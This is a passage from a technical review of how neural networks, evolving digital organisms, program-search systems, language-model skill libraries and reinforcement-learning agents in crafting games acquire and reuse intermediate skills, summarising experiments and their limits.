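This simple count assumes that all parts are equally hard. Minniti, Kulanthaivelu and Sproat (2026), in *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units*, drop this assumption and derive an approximate rule for the time T that a part takes to learn:

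T ∝ κ / p

Here p is the *demand*, the share of examples that need the part, and κ is the *conditional complexity*, how hard the part is to learn given the skills the network already has. For example, x⁸ is hard to learn from scratch but easier for a network that can already square a number, because it only has to square three times.

One of their experiments, with 32 tasks, shows that difficulty can outweigh demand. Each task combines a single bit of its own with a three-bit parity that eight tasks share. In the task they examined most closely, the network learned the task's own bit by step 750 and the shared parity only by step 12,550. The shared part took about 17 times as many steps to learn, even though it had more demand. If the eight tasks are equally common, the rule implies that the shared part was about 130 times as hard. The leap formula gives a similar ratio, about 96 for an input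 of 96 bits. The agreement may be a coincidence, because the timing comes from one task in one training run.

The network could learn one part before the other because the tasks combine their parts with NAND, a logical operation whose result is 0 only if both inputs are 1. A network that has learned only the task's own bit can always answer correctly when that bit is 0, which is half the time, so its error drops to a plateau halfway through learning. If the tasks had combined their parts by parity, each would have given almost no signal for the shared part, and the signals from five or eight tasks would still have added up to almost nothing.

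### Parents, children and shortcuts

Minniti and colleagues also arranged parities in trees, a design they call *hierarchical sparse parity*. Each task at the top of a tree is a parity of two bits. Every other task is the NAND of its parent task's answer and a new two-bit parity. The network is given only the bits, a label for the task and the correct answer, so it has to learn any connection between parent and child itself.

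With 60 tasks at several depths, learning time was almost exactly inversely proportional to frequency (the fitted exponent was 0.98). Each level of depth added about 14% to the time, so a task four levels below the top would take about 1.7 times as long as a top-level task of the same frequency. Frequency predicts learning time less precisely for individual tasks. In five runs with 64 separate parities, the rank correlation between the two ranged from −0.63 to −0.80.

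Whether a network learns parents before children depends on how often each appears. In trees with two levels, Minniti and colleagues changed only this ratio and counted the cases in which the network learned a child first:

| Frequency of a child relative to its parent | Child learned first |
|---|---|
| 1.1 | 0 of 96 |
| 2 | 7 of 96 |
| 5 | 73 of 96 |

The target functions are the same in all three rows. When children are much more common, the network usually learns them directly instead of building on the parent. It can do this because the children's own examples give partial credit for each parity. An easier task may therefore need to appear often enough, compared with the harder ones, for a network to build on it.

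Learning the parent first is only weak evidence of reuse, since a network could learn the parent and then learn the child separately. Minniti and colleagues therefore say that their depth measurements do not establish that the network reuses the parent's result.

In a less artificial task, they trained transformers on only 300 examples to write numbers in English words. They wrote a short program for the task and trained a separate network whose units corresponded to the program's subroutines. They then used that network's intermediate results as extra training targets for an ordinary transformer. This raised the share of numbers written entirely correctly from 84.9% to 94.7%, and from 61.7% to 89.0% for numbers with zeros between other digits, such as 3002. Writing many numbers requires skipping a zero, but a small training set does little to teach this skill. The extra targets work much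 like Wies and colleagues' labels for intermediate results, and they also require someone to know how to break the task down.

### The neural race

*The Neural Race Reduction* (Saxe, Sodhani and Lewallen, 2022) explains why a network that has to perform many tasks tends to learn one shared version of a part the tasks have in common, even though learning it separately for each task could fit the training data just as well. The paper studies *gated linear networks*. A plain linear network can only compute weighted sums of its inputs, however many layers it has. Gates are switches that turn parts of the network on or off depending on the input, which lets the network compute more complicated functions. Saxe and colleagues set the gates in advance and train only the weights.

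In such a network, the gradient for a weight is a sum with one term for each route from input to output that passes through that weight. A layer that belongs to more routes therefore learns faster, other things being equal.

Their main example has seven input channels, a middle layer and seven output channels. For each item, one input channel and one output channel are on, and the network must produce a fixed set of features that depends on the item but not on which channels are on. Each input channel is trained with only four of the seven output channels, so training covers 28 of the 49 possible input-output routes. Each input channel's weights are used in four of these routes, while the middle layer is used in all 28, seven times as many.

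Let a be the strength of the weights in each input and output channel, b the strength of the middle layer, and e the remaining error. Saxe and colleagues show that the whole network then follows two equations, which apply separately to each pattern in the data:

da/dt = abe/7

db/dt = a²e

When a and b are equal, b grows seven times as fast as a. The equations imply that 7a² − b² never changes. If both strengths start near 0, b therefore stays close to √7 times a, and the middle layer ends up about 2.6 times as strong as the others. The ratio is less than seven because b's growth depends on a, so the middle layer cannot grow much stronger than the channels that feed it.

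After training, the network also gave correct answers on the 21 routes it had never seen. All seven input channels had learned to turn a given item into the same internal pattern, and every output channel had learned to read it. This kind of generalization requires the task to be the same for every route. The network also had gates that already separated the channels correctly.

Saxe and colleagues describe this kind of learning as a race between pathways. Suppose a network has one middle pathway, shared by all 28 routes, and 28 private pathways, each serving one route. The shared pathway receives signal on every example, so it grows first. Once it produces the right outputs, little error remains, and gradient descent stops changing the private pathways before they have learned much. Both solutions fit the data, but the network ends up with the one it learns sooner. This inductive bias towards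 reuse comes from learning speed alone, without any reward for a small or tidy solution.

### Shared neurons in ordinary networks

Most neural networks have no gates that an experimenter sets in advance, but many use ReLU neurons, which output 0 when their weighted sum is negative and so act as switches that depend on the weights. In *Make Haste Slowly*, Jarvis, Klein and colleagues (2025) look for a gated linear network that behaves exactly like a given ReLU network throughout training, and use its gates to describe what the ReLU network has learned.

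The first experiment tested whether ReLU networks follow the solution that is fastest to learn. The task was to sort four points into two classes. A flat boundary can separate the classes if there is a gap between them in one dimension. A more complicated solution treats each point separately and works with or without the gap. The flat boundary is faster to learn when the gap is large, and the complicated solution is faster when the gap is small. The ReLU networks closely followed whichever was faster, so they switched to the complicated solution while a flat boundary could still separate the classes.

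In Jarvis and colleagues' main task, the input names an object and one of three contexts, and the network must list the object's properties. Some properties belong in the answer in every context, and others in only one. They found one group of neurons that was always active, as expected for the common properties, and three groups that were each active in two of the three contexts. No neurons responded to only one context, though the obvious design would have a separate group for each. They show that, among the arrangements this kind of network can implement for the task, this four-group arrangement learns fastest.

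Reuse increased with the number of contexts. Each of these groups was active in C − 1 of C contexts, so with five contexts, each was active in four. When a second hidden layer was added, the first layer was active for every input, and groups in the second layer were again active in two out of three contexts.

But neurons can be shared without forming a separate, reusable skill. A group active in two contexts also produces some wrong outputs, which the other groups cancel, so removing one group would cause the rest to make mistakes. Michaud and colleagues met a related problem when they trained networks on two unrelated composite parities and then tried to remove one. They pruned as many neurons as they could while keeping the first parity recoverable with a little retraining, but the network could often still recover some performance on the second. The overlap between the two varied a lot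 across training runs.

The analysis by Jarvis and colleagues works only when a few groups can describe the network. Otherwise, the gated version is as hard to interpret as the original. Even in their own task, networks with two hidden layers learned at different speeds across runs and did not always find the best features.

### Gradient conflict

Training on one task can improve performance on another (*positive transfer*) or worsen it (*negative transfer*). One possible cause of negative transfer is *gradient conflict*, which occurs when training on two tasks pushes their shared weights in opposing directions.

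Suppose two tasks share two weights. Task A would change them by (2, 1) and task B by (−1, 1). The dot product of these changes is (2 × −1) + (1 × 1) = −1, and a negative dot product means that the gradients conflict. Training on both tasks changes the weights by the sum, (1, 2). The dot product of this sum with B's own change measures how much task B improves. It is −1 + 2 = 1, compared with 2 when training on B alone, so task B still improves, but half as fast.

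If task A has larger gradients and would change the weights by (4, 1), the sum is (3, 2), and the result for task B is −3 + 2 = −1, so each step makes performance on task B worse. Large rewards tend to produce large gradients, so a task with large rewards can keep the system from learning the others unless the training method corrects for scale.

The simple count also fails when tasks push a shared weight in opposite directions. If five tasks all push the weight up equally hard, it gets five times the signal it would get from one. If three push it up and two push it down just as hard, it gets no more signal than from one task.

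### Nine tasks for a simulated humanoid

Robot control tasks have much in common, but they also differ in many ways. In *Scaling Tasks, Not Samples*, Liu, Ye and colleagues (2026) trained an agent called EZ-M on nine movement tasks for a simulated humanoid robot, including standing, walking, running, climbing stairs and crawling. EZ-M has a *world model*, a network that predicts what will happen after an action, and it chooses actions by searching through these predictions. Agents without such a search are called *model-free*.

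Liu and colleagues trained agents on one, four or nine tasks at a time and compared average performance on the same eight tasks. With the total number of environment steps held equal, a task in the group of nine had only about a ninth as much experience of its own as a task trained alone. Performance still improved from one task to four and again from four to nine, so experience from the other tasks more than made up for the difference. The result comes from three training runs per setting.

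Their explanation is that the physics is the same in every task. Walking and crawling may require different actions from the same position, but bending a knee has the same effect in both. Every task therefore trains the part of the world model that predicts movement, and only the rewards have to be learned separately. If physics takes 900,000 steps to learn and each reward takes 100,000, nine tasks need 9 million steps in total when they share nothing, but 1.8 million when they share the physics.

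Liu and colleagues use this kind of calculation to argue that world models scale better with the number of tasks than model-free agents do. But they assume the worst case for model-free agents, in which tasks interfere so much that the agent must learn each one from scratch. The calculation therefore explains why a world model could help, but doesn't show that model-free agents must do badly.

They also measured how similar the gradients of different tasks were. In EZ-M, the gradients for walking and running were more similar than those for walking and crawling throughout training. In BRC, a model-free agent, the gradients were less similar than in EZ-M, even for walking and running. This supports their explanation, but it covers only two pairs of tasks, and BRC is also much larger, with about a billion weights compared with EZ-M's 16 million.

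To limit interference, EZ-M also receives a learned code for the current task, and it keeps a separate store of past experience for each task so that no task dominates training. When Liu and colleagues removed one component at a time, performance fell most without the separate stores. The benefit of more tasks therefore depends on both the physics the tasks share and how the training method mixes them.

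### Six skills in one network

Yan and Ye (2026), in *Tree Learning*, report the opposite result for another simulated humanoid. They trained a single policy network on walking, running, squatting, jumping, crawling and standing on one leg, and compared it with a separate network for each skill. Both approaches used a total of 10 million environment steps. The separate networks earned more reward on all six skills, and the differences for running and jumping were very large:

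| Skill | One network for all six | Separate networks |
|---|---|---|
| Jumping | 99 | 990 |
| Running | 609 | 6,138 |

Yan and Ye attribute the difference to gradient conflict caused by very different reward functions. This is plausible, because a standing robot has to crouch and stay down for one skill and leave the ground for another. But they did not measure the gradients, and other differences could have contributed, such as six networks having more weights in total than one. Both joint scores are also almost exactly a tenth of the separate ones, so differences in episode length or in how the rewards were added up may have contributed too.

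The separate networks also benefited from earlier training. Tree Learning first trains a network to walk, then copies its weights as the starting point for other skills. Running and squatting start from walking, and jumping starts from squatting. This is positive transfer, since the new network begins with what the old one learned about balance and movement. Once copied, the weights for each skill change independently, so learning to jump can neither damage nor improve squatting. The robot also has to store another network for every new skill.

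The two results are therefore compatible. EZ-M benefits from training tasks together because much of what they share is a prediction that is the same for each task, and because it balances the data and labels each task. In Yan and Ye's joint network, training on all six skills adjusts the same weights for selecting the robot's actions, which is where the skills' requirements differ most. In both studies, experience from one movement task helped with others. The methods differ in whether tasks keep sharing weights after the common part has been learned.

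An agent may get this benefit from a world model without using it to plan. *Representation Learning Enables Scalable Multitask Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Obando-Ceron, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies MR.Q, a model-free agent that learns to predict the next state, the reward and whether the episode will end. MR.Q uses these predictions only to train its internal representation of the situation, not to plan. After 10 million steps, it matched or outperformed Newt, a recent agent that plans with a world model, across ten groups of tasks.

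If this result holds more widely, Liu and colleagues are right that shared predictions help but wrong to expect the advantage only from agents that plan. However, the comparison with Newt is a fairly weak test, because TD3, a simpler model-free agent without any predictive training, also did as well as Newt or better in the four groups where Obando-Ceron and colleagues tested it. Comparing MR.Q with TD3 is a better test of the value of prediction, and MR.Q did better in three of those groups and about equally well in the fourth.

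## Digital evolution and program search: reusable parts without gradients

A staircase of easier parts helps gradient descent because each part the network learns strengthens the gradient for the next. Evolution and program search don't use gradients. Evolution makes random changes and keeps the variants that reproduce fastest, while program search tries candidate programs until one works. If easier parts help these methods too, the benefit can't depend only on how gradients behave.

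### Nine logic functions in Avida

In *The evolutionary origin of complex features* (2003), Lenski, Ofria and colleagues used Avida, software in which small computer programs copy themselves, mutate and compete. Each program, or digital organism, is a loop of instructions drawn from 26 types. The ancestor had 50 instructions, of which 15 copied the program and 35 did nothing. Copying errors replace, insert or delete instructions, with an average of 0.225 errors each time the ancestor is copied. A population holds 3,600 organisms, and each new one replaces another.

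Organisms that run faster leave more copies. An organism can speed up by performing any of nine logic functions on 32-bit numbers. The easiest functions double its speed, and the hardest, EQU, multiplies it by 32. EQU outputs a 1 wherever two input numbers have the same bit and a 0 wherever they differ, so it is a two-bit parity calculated 32 times. An organism that outputs 31 of the 32 bits correctly gets no speed increase.

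The shortest EQU program that Lenski and colleagues could write has 19 instructions. The ancestor already had three of them, so it was at least 16 mutations away. At Avida's error rates, a particular replacement occurs about once in 10,000 copies, so the chance of 16 particular replacements in the same copy is about 1 in 10^64. The real odds are better, because many different programs compute EQU and harmless mutations can accumulate over generations. But selection does not preserve the earlier steps unless they are rewarded.

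Each population evolved for about 16,000 ancestral generations:

| Functions rewarded | Populations that evolved EQU |
|---|---|
| All nine | 23 of 50 |
| EQU and all but one or two of the others | 124 of 360 |
| EQU only | 0 of 50 |

Zero successes in 50 populations is compatible with a true success rate of up to about 6%, far below the 46% in the first row. The populations in the last row tested more genomes on average than those rewarded for everything (21.5 million compared with 12.2 million), so a lack of trials does not explain their failure. They tested more because their programs tended to stay shorter and copy themselves faster.

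No particular simpler function was necessary for EQU to evolve. Lenski and colleagues tried all 36 ways of removing the rewards for one or two of the eight simpler functions, and EQU evolved at least once in each case. The overall success rate was not significantly lower than with all nine rewards. This resembles the leap results for gradient descent, where the size of the largest gap matters more than which intermediate steps are available.

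### Harmful steps on the way to EQU

Lenski and colleagues also traced every mutation in one successful population. The first organism to perform EQU had 60 instructions. The researchers replaced each one in turn with an instruction that does nothing, and found that 35 were necessary for EQU. Of these, 22 were also necessary for simpler functions. All but one of the 35 had appeared before any organism performed EQU.

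The mutation that completed EQU also broke a simpler function, AND. The mutation just before it had broken another, NAND, and cut the organism's fitness by more than half. Only two organisms ever had the resulting genome. When Lenski and colleagues reversed that earlier mutation in the first EQU organism, EQU disappeared, so the harmful mutation had been necessary on this path. Losing NAND halved the organism's reward and losing AND divided it by 4, but gaining EQU multiplied it by 32, so the reward rose fourfold overall.

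In five of the 23 populations that evolved EQU, the mutation just before it was harmful, and in three of those five EQU depended on that mutation. A population can get through such a drop in fitness because a harmful mutation slows an organism's reproduction but doesn't always stop it. The drop probably has to be brief, since an organism at half the normal fitness is unlikely to have descendants for long.

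In 20 of the 23 populations, the mutation that produced EQU destroyed at least one simpler function. Evolution in Avida therefore repurposes existing parts, often breaking the old function.

Lenski and colleagues anticipate the objection that they "stacked the deck" by rewarding useful intermediate functions, and reply that this is exactly what evolutionary theory requires. The reply is sound as an account of how complex features can evolve, but the experiment does not show where suitable intermediate rewards come from when nobody has designed them.

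### Goals that change but share subproblems

Parts can also evolve without rewards of their own if the overall goal keeps changing. In simulations published in 2005, Kashtan and Alon evolved circuits of simple logic gates towards the goal

(x XOR y) AND (z XOR w)

where XOR is true if exactly one of its two inputs is true. Every 20 generations they switched the AND in the middle to OR, or back again. A circuit that calculates the two XORs separately and then combines them needs to change only its last part after a switch. A circuit whose gates are all entangled may need changes throughout. The changing goals produced circuits with separate parts, or *modules*, while a fixed goal usually produced entangled ones.

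Kashtan, Noor and Alon (2007), in *Varying environments can speed up evolution*, measured how many generations a random population needs to reach a goal. Across their simulations, the largest speed-ups came with *modularly varying goals*, which change but keep some of the same subproblems, and these speed-ups increased with the difficulty of the goal.

*An Analytically Solvable Model for Rapid Evolution of Modular Structure* (2009) explains, for a simplified case, how switching between goals can speed up the evolution of modular designs. With a fixed goal, many changes to a design have almost no effect on fitness, so the population drifts across a plateau. When the goal switches, the same changes have a large effect. Alternating between goals therefore creates a slope in directions that were flat before, and climbing it leads the population to the modular design. This design adapts quickly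 after each switch, though it is not the best one for either goal alone. Most random goals without shared subproblems provide no such slope. Switching between them generally doesn't speed up evolution and instead leads to what the paper calls "evolutionary confusion".

It is hard to predict from these results which real environments would produce modules. An Alignment Forum post, *Introduction - what is modularity, and why should we care?*, argues that the papers proposing modularly varying goals never properly define what makes a change modular. Modules can also evolve for other reasons. In *The evolutionary origins of modularity* (2013), networks that had to solve five separate XOR problems almost always evolved separate modules when each connection was penalized, and almost never did otherwise. The penalized networks also performed better. A modular design is therefore weak evidence that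 its ancestors faced changing goals.

### What a population inherits

*Facilitated Variation* (2008) reports that populations evolved under modularly varying goals adapt more quickly to new goals built from the same subproblems. Their genomes contain positions where a single mutation greatly changes one module but barely affects the others. Selection has thus produced an inductive bias that makes more of the possible mutations useful, provided that the new goal resembles the old ones.

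Networks can even inherit a bias that improves their performance only once they are trained. Midler and Pan Vazquez (2025), in *Evolution imposes an inductive bias that alters and accelerates learning dynamics*, evolved the starting weights of neural networks. In each generation, they trained the networks briefly with gradient descent and selected those that then performed best. The next generation inherited the weights from before this training, with some random changes, so it inherited nothing its parents had learned.

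On a pole-balancing task, the evolved networks were no better than untrained ones before further training. They kept the pole up for about 5 steps out of 1,000, while the untrained networks managed about 7. Unlike the untrained networks, they followed a consistent strategy, and their choices between left and right agreed with those of fully trained networks more often than expected by chance. On a second task, matching items with their attributes, the evolved networks also performed poorly at first but learned faster. A network with random starting weights needed 1,597 passes through the data to reach a set standard, while one with weights from 4,000 generations of evolution needed 148.

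This comparison leaves out the training during those 4,000 generations, so evolution saves effort overall only if many later networks use the same starting weights. The networks also evolved on the task they later learned, so the result doesn't show that the weights would help with a different task.

### DreamCoder: search, extract, search again

DreamCoder, which Ellis, Wong and colleagues (2020) describe in *DreamCoder*, stores its reusable parts explicitly. It solves tasks by writing short programs, and it learns by adding useful program fragments to a library, a method called *library learning*. It repeats a loop with three phases:

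1. In the wake phase, it searches for programs that solve the tasks, trying the most probable ones first.
2. In the abstraction phase, it looks for fragments that several solutions share and adds them to the library as new functions.
3. In the dreaming phase, it trains a neural network to predict which functions a task needs. Half of the practice tasks are ones it has already solved, and the other half come from random programs written with the current library.

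A library of reusable functions shrinks the search by making solutions shorter. If a program consists of d function calls and each call can be any of b functions, there are about b^d programs to try. Suppose the language has 10 functions, and two tasks, doubling every number in a list and subtracting one from every number, each need 8 calls. The search covers up to 10^8, or 100 million, programs per task. Six of the 8 calls are the same in both solutions and only step through the list. DreamCoder stores these six as a new function, which programmers call *map*. Each solution now takes 3 calls from a language of 11 functions, so there are only 11^3, or 1,331, programs to try.

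The saving is greater for harder tasks. A task that walks through the list twice and needs 4 other calls takes 16 calls in the original language, so there are 10^16 possible programs. With *map* it takes 6 calls, or about 1.8 million possible programs. A computer that tests a million programs per second would need more than 300 years to search without *map* and about two seconds with it.

A library entry that doesn't shorten the solution makes the search longer. If the original language gains 20 functions that are useless for an 8-call task, the number of programs rises from 10^8 to 30^8, more than a 6,000-fold increase. DreamCoder limits this increase in two ways. Its neural network gives unlikely functions a low probability, so the search rarely reaches them. Its abstraction phase adds a fragment only if doing so reduces the combined length of the library and all the solutions. In the example,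 the two solutions originally take 16 calls. With *map*, the library entry takes 6 calls and each solution takes 3, for a combined total of 12. With only one solution, the total would rise from 8 calls to 9, so DreamCoder would not add the entry.

Shared fragments are often hard to spot because two programs can do the same thing in different ways. DreamCoder therefore rewrites its solutions into equivalent forms before comparing them. There were about 10^14 possible rewritings for *map*, which DreamCoder stored compactly enough to search in minutes.

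Later entries in DreamCoder's library build on earlier ones. DreamCoder learned to filter a list, then used this to find the largest number, then the nth largest, and finally to sort the list. The sorting program has 5 calls when written with the library, and DreamCoder found it in under ten minutes. The same program has 32 calls in the original language, and Ellis and colleagues estimate that brute-force search would need more than 10^72 years to find it.

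To find out which parts of the system matter, Ellis and colleagues compared it with versions that lacked the library phase or the neural network, and with several other methods, including one that stored whole solutions instead of shared fragments. The full system solved the most new tasks in every domain. It solved nearly all of them in drawing pictures and building block towers, where no alternative solved more than 60%. The library therefore contributes something that neither the network nor a memory of old solutions can replace.

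The loop can start only if some tasks have solutions short enough to find in the original language. If every task were hard, DreamCoder would have no solutions to extract fragments from, much as a language model learns nothing from problems it never solves.

### Libraries that nobody borrows from

Language models can also build libraries by writing functions or instructions and saving them for later tasks. Better results don't prove that they reuse what they saved. In *LLM Library Learning Fails*, Berlot-Attwell, Rudzicz and Si (2025) examined LEGO-Prover, a system that proves mathematical theorems and stores lemmas (smaller results) for use in other proofs. Using GPT-4o-mini, LEGO-Prover found 189 successful proofs. Of these, 13 contained a stored lemma word for word, but no lemma appeared word for word in more than one proof. One lemma's name appeared in a second proof, but in a faulty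 step that an automatic correction replaced.

LEGO-Prover could still benefit from old lemmas by adapting them instead of copying them. To test this, Berlot-Attwell and colleagues measured how much of each lemma reappeared in the proofs. Lemmas that the model had been given were more likely than others to resemble part of one proof, but no more likely to resemble parts of two proofs, so LEGO-Prover uses its lemmas but does not reuse them across proofs.

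LEGO-Prover's apparent advantage over a simpler method without a library came from extra computation. With GPT-4o and the same number of attempts, LEGO-Prover solved 29.3% of a sample of problems and the simpler method solved 23.1%, but each LEGO-Prover attempt used about six times as much computation. With equal computation, the scores were 23.8% and 23.1%, a difference within the variation between runs. *Library Learning Doesn't* (2024) had already concluded that reuse played only a limited role in LEGO-Prover and in a second system, TroVE.

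These tests used models that are now old, and newer ones do reuse some of what they store. In *ContinualSkillBench* (2026), GPT-5.3-Codex kept a smaller library of more general skills than the older GPT-4o did, and used it more often.

*SEAR* (2026) gives more detailed counts for language models that write programs for robots and pass their libraries from task to task. Anthropic's Opus reused 202 skills 660 times in total, while the other models reused between 26 and 126 skills. The most used tenth of the skills accounted for 40 to 68% of all uses, and most of the stored material was never used. The skills that carried over included routines for grasping objects and controlling the robot's movements.

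The libraries helped most on tasks where a model struggled without them. The two weakest models gained 33 and 39 percentage points on tasks they solved less than half the time without a library, compared with 2 and 4 points on tasks they could already solve. Libraries can also hurt performance at first. Kimi K3 performed 26 points worse with the library over the first seven steps of a series of robot tasks, but 24 to 35 points better from step 28 onwards.

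Unused skills affect a language model differently from DreamCoder. *Skill-Use* (2026) tested models with libraries of 1, 10, 20 and 30 skills, each containing only one skill that was right for the task. Performance dropped when the library grew from 1 skill to 10, then changed little. The models seldom chose the wrong skill, and most failures came from using no skill. So a larger library doesn't always multiply the work of finding the right skill, but a model still has to recognise that it needs one.

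Whether a library is worth building also depends on the effort of building it and how much work remains that could use it. *What Does a Skill Actually Do?* (2026), a review of such evaluations, points out that comparing mature libraries doesn't establish how much effort a new library would take for a short series of tasks.

### Where selection and search part from gradient descent

Avida's populations never found EQU without rewards for simpler functions, and DreamCoder could not have found its sorting program without solving easier tasks first. Gradient descent has the same difficulty with a long parity. Whatever the method, the chances of getting each part right multiply, as in the key-and-door example, so the chance of getting them all right at once shrinks as the number of parts grows.

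The methods differ in the intermediate stages they can pass through. Gradient descent needs small weight changes to reduce the error, at least on average. Under selection, a harmful change can persist long enough for another mutation to make it useful. Program search tests complete programs, so unfinished ones don't need to work, but the computation it needs grows exponentially with the length of the program.

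The preference for reuse also has a different source in each system. DreamCoder explicitly rewards short libraries and short programs. In Saxe and colleagues' gated networks, shared parts come to dominate because they learn faster. Avida has no rule favouring reuse, but mutations act on existing instructions, so new functions tend to incorporate old ones.

The effect of a new function on an old one depends on how the method stores the old one. A DreamCoder program calls a library function without changing it, so every earlier program that relies on the function still works. In Avida, as in a network whose tasks share weights, acquiring a new function can alter the parts the old one depends on.

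## Crafting games: long chains of prerequisites

DreamCoder and Avida's organisms reached hard solutions because they also got credit for easier tasks along the way. Games in which players make tools pose the same problem for reinforcement learning, with much longer chains of prerequisites than finding a key to open a door. In Minecraft, the best known of these games, players explore a world made of blocks, gather materials and turn them into tools. Mining a diamond requires an iron pickaxe, mining the iron requires a stone pickaxe, and the chain continues back to the first piece of wood.

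*Benchmarking the Spectrum of Agent Capabilities* (Hafner, 2021) introduced Crafter, a simpler and faster two-dimensional version of Minecraft for research. Each episode takes place in a new random world, and the agent sees only a small image of its surroundings and its inventory. It has to eat, drink, sleep and defend itself against monsters. An episode ends when the agent dies or after 10,000 steps.

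### What each step needs and what it earns

Crafter has 22 achievements, from drinking water to collecting a diamond. Their prerequisites are up to eight levels deep, according to *Goal-Guided Efficient Exploration via Large Language Model in Reinforcement Learning* (2025). The table lists the eight steps to the diamond and how often humans, DreamerV2 and PPO completed each one. The humans were five people who had practised for several hours. DreamerV2 is an agent that learns a world model, and PPO is a widely used policy gradient method.

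| Step | What it needs | Humans | DreamerV2 | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collect wood | nothing | 100% | 92.7% | 83.0% |
| Place a table | wood | 100% | 85.7% | 66.1% |
| Make a wood pickaxe | wood, a table nearby | 100% | 59.6% | 21.1% |
| Collect stone | wood pickaxe | 100% | 42.7% | 3.0% |
| Make a stone pickaxe | wood, stone, a table nearby | 78% | 0.2% | 0.0% |
| Collect iron | stone pickaxe | 53% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
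| Make an iron pickaxe | wood, coal, iron, a table and a furnace nearby | 26% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Collect a diamond | iron pickaxe | 12% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The agents trained for 1 million steps, the standard amount for Crafter, and their percentages cover all training episodes, including the early ones. DreamerV2's percentages drop most sharply at the stone pickaxe. To make one, the agent must have wood and stone at the same time and stand near a table. If it has used up its wood or left the table to find stone, it has to go back.

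Crafter gives the agent a reward of 1 the first time it unlocks each achievement in an episode. It also subtracts 0.1 for each health point lost and adds 0.1 for each one recovered. All eight steps in the table are achievements, so each is a terminal goal as well as an instrumental subgoal. An agent that makes a pickaxe has therefore found a rewarded step towards the diamond, not an unrewarded one. But it still had to discover the order of the steps, which it isn't given, and learn some unrewarded actions, such as collecting more wood after the first piece and carrying it back to a crafting table.

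Hafner also trained agents without these rewards. Plan2Explore, which builds on DreamerV2, seeks out situations from which its world model can learn the most. It made a wood pickaxe in 3.3% of episodes and collected stone in 0.5%. DreamerV2 with rewards achieved 59.6% and 42.7%, and an agent acting at random achieved 0.3% and 0.0%. Curiosity therefore helps, but much less than the rewards do. The comparison somewhat exaggerates the difference, because a curious agent has no reason to repeat a step it has already learned about.

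Better evidence of unaided subgoals comes from a much longer run, in which DreamerV2 trained for 50 million steps. It learned to dig caves and close the entrances with stones, which kept zombies out at night. It also built bridges and tunnels, and sometimes defended its saplings from monsters until it could eat the fruit. Crafter has no achievement for a shelter or a bridge, although a shelter saves health points. Hafner reports these behaviours from watching the agent, but not how often they occurred.

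To compare agents, Crafter uses a score that gives extra weight to rare achievements:

score = exp( (1/22) Σ ln(1 + sᵢ) ) − 1

where sᵢ is the percentage of episodes in which the agent unlocks achievement i. Raising the diamond rate from 0% to 1% adds 0.69 to the sum, about 13 times as much as raising the wood rate from 90% to 95%. Human experts scored 50.5%, DreamerV2 10.0% and PPO 4.6%.

### How DreamerV3 reached a diamond

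DreamerV3 was the first agent to collect diamonds in Minecraft without human demonstrations or a curriculum. In *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models*, Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues (2023) gave it a reward of 1 the first time it obtained each of 12 items in an episode. The items were a log, a plank, a stick, a crafting table, cobblestone, a furnace, iron ore, an iron ingot, a diamond, and wooden, stone and iron pickaxes. The agent also gained or lost 0.01 for each heart of health it gained or lost. As in Crafter, further copies of an item earned nothing, so the agent had to learn for itself to collect enough material for the next tool.

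The environment also made the task easier in other ways. The agent could craft an item with a single action, and it didn't have to hold a key down for a long time to break a block. Its input included the largest number of each item it had held so far, which indicated the milestones it had already reached.

DreamerV3 consists of three networks that train at the same time:

1. The world model compresses what the agent observes and learns to predict the next compressed state, the reward and whether the episode will continue.
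2. The critic estimates how much reward will follow from a given state.
3. The actor chooses actions. It trains on sequences of about 15 steps that the world model generates, and the critic's estimate at the end of each sequence stands in for all later rewards.

When it plays, the agent follows the actor and does not search ahead. It has no list of subgoals and no separate module for choosing them.

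The intermediate rewards are essential to this design because DreamerV3 discounts future rewards by a factor of 0.997 per step. A reward 1,000 steps away counts for about 5% of its value. Experienced human players need about 20 minutes to get a diamond, or 24,000 steps at the game's rate of 20 per second. Over that many steps, the diamond's reward shrinks to less than one part in 10^31 of its value, far too little for the agent to learn from it to collect its first log. The agent learns that from the reward for the log itself, and the later milestones shorten the gaps between rewards on the way to the diamond.

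All ten training runs found at least one diamond within 100 million steps, but at the end of training the agent got a diamond in only 0.4% of episodes. Its average reward was 9.1. Three other agents, IMPALA, Rainbow and PPO, earned 7.1, 6.3 and 5.1 with the same milestones. None of them ever found a diamond, so rewarding milestones was not enough for every agent to find one.

Part of DreamerV3's advantage probably comes from learning when there is no reward. On a separate set of 14 tasks, Hafner and colleagues blocked different training signals from shaping the world model's internal representation. Performance fell more when they blocked the signal for reconstructing what the agent sees than when they blocked the signals from rewards and values. The agent gets a new image at every step, so it can learn how the world works during the long stretches between milestones.

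### Agents without a built-in hierarchy in Crafter

Moon, Yeom and colleagues (2023), in *Discovering Hierarchical Achievements in Reinforcement Learning via Contrastive Learning*, found that plain PPO could make progress through a chain of prerequisites without planning in terms of subgoals. Using a larger network and normalizing its activations and value targets raised PPO's Crafter score from 8.2% to 15.6%. DreamerV3 scored 14.8% with about 50 times as many weights, but the difference in score is within the variation between runs, and DreamerV3 earned slightly more reward per episode (10.9 compared with 10.3).

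SEA, an agent that reconstructs the graph of achievements and plans over it, scored only 1.2% when Moon and colleagues limited every agent to 1 million steps. This was a harsh test, since SEA's designers gave it 200 million steps of recorded play to reconstruct the graph. But it shows how much experience an explicit hierarchy can need before it becomes useful.

Moon and colleagues then looked for traces of subgoals inside the PPO network. They recorded its internal activity during episodes played by an expert policy and trained a linear classifier to predict which achievement the expert would unlock next. The classifier was right 44.9% of the time. Guessing at random among the 22 achievements would be right 4.5% of the time, although always guessing a common one would do better. The classifier's confidence was also low, with a median probability of only 0.24 for the correct achievement.

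This finding inspired a training method, *achievement distillation*, which strengthens that information in three ways:

- Within an episode, it trains the network to represent each situation and action similarly to the achievement that comes next. It represents an achievement by the change in the network's activity when the agent unlocks it.
- Across episodes, it matches achievements that appear to be the same and makes their representations more alike.
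- It gives the agent a memory of the last achievement it unlocked.

The score rose from 15.6% to 19.0% with the first part alone, to 20.4% with the second and to 21.8% with all three. The agent collected iron in more than 3% of episodes, about 20 times as often as DreamerV3, and found a diamond in some runs. The classifier's accuracy rose to 73.6% and its median confidence to 0.75.

The method uses the reward to detect when the agent unlocks an achievement, so the environment's designer still decides what counts as a subgoal, even though the method doesn't need the names or number of the achievements. The classifier's success is also only weak evidence that the agent represents a subgoal of its own, because an expert chose the actions in those episodes and you can often predict what comes next from the inventory. For example, a player who has wood and stone and is standing beside a table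 will probably make a stone pickaxe.

### The best results of 2025 and 2026

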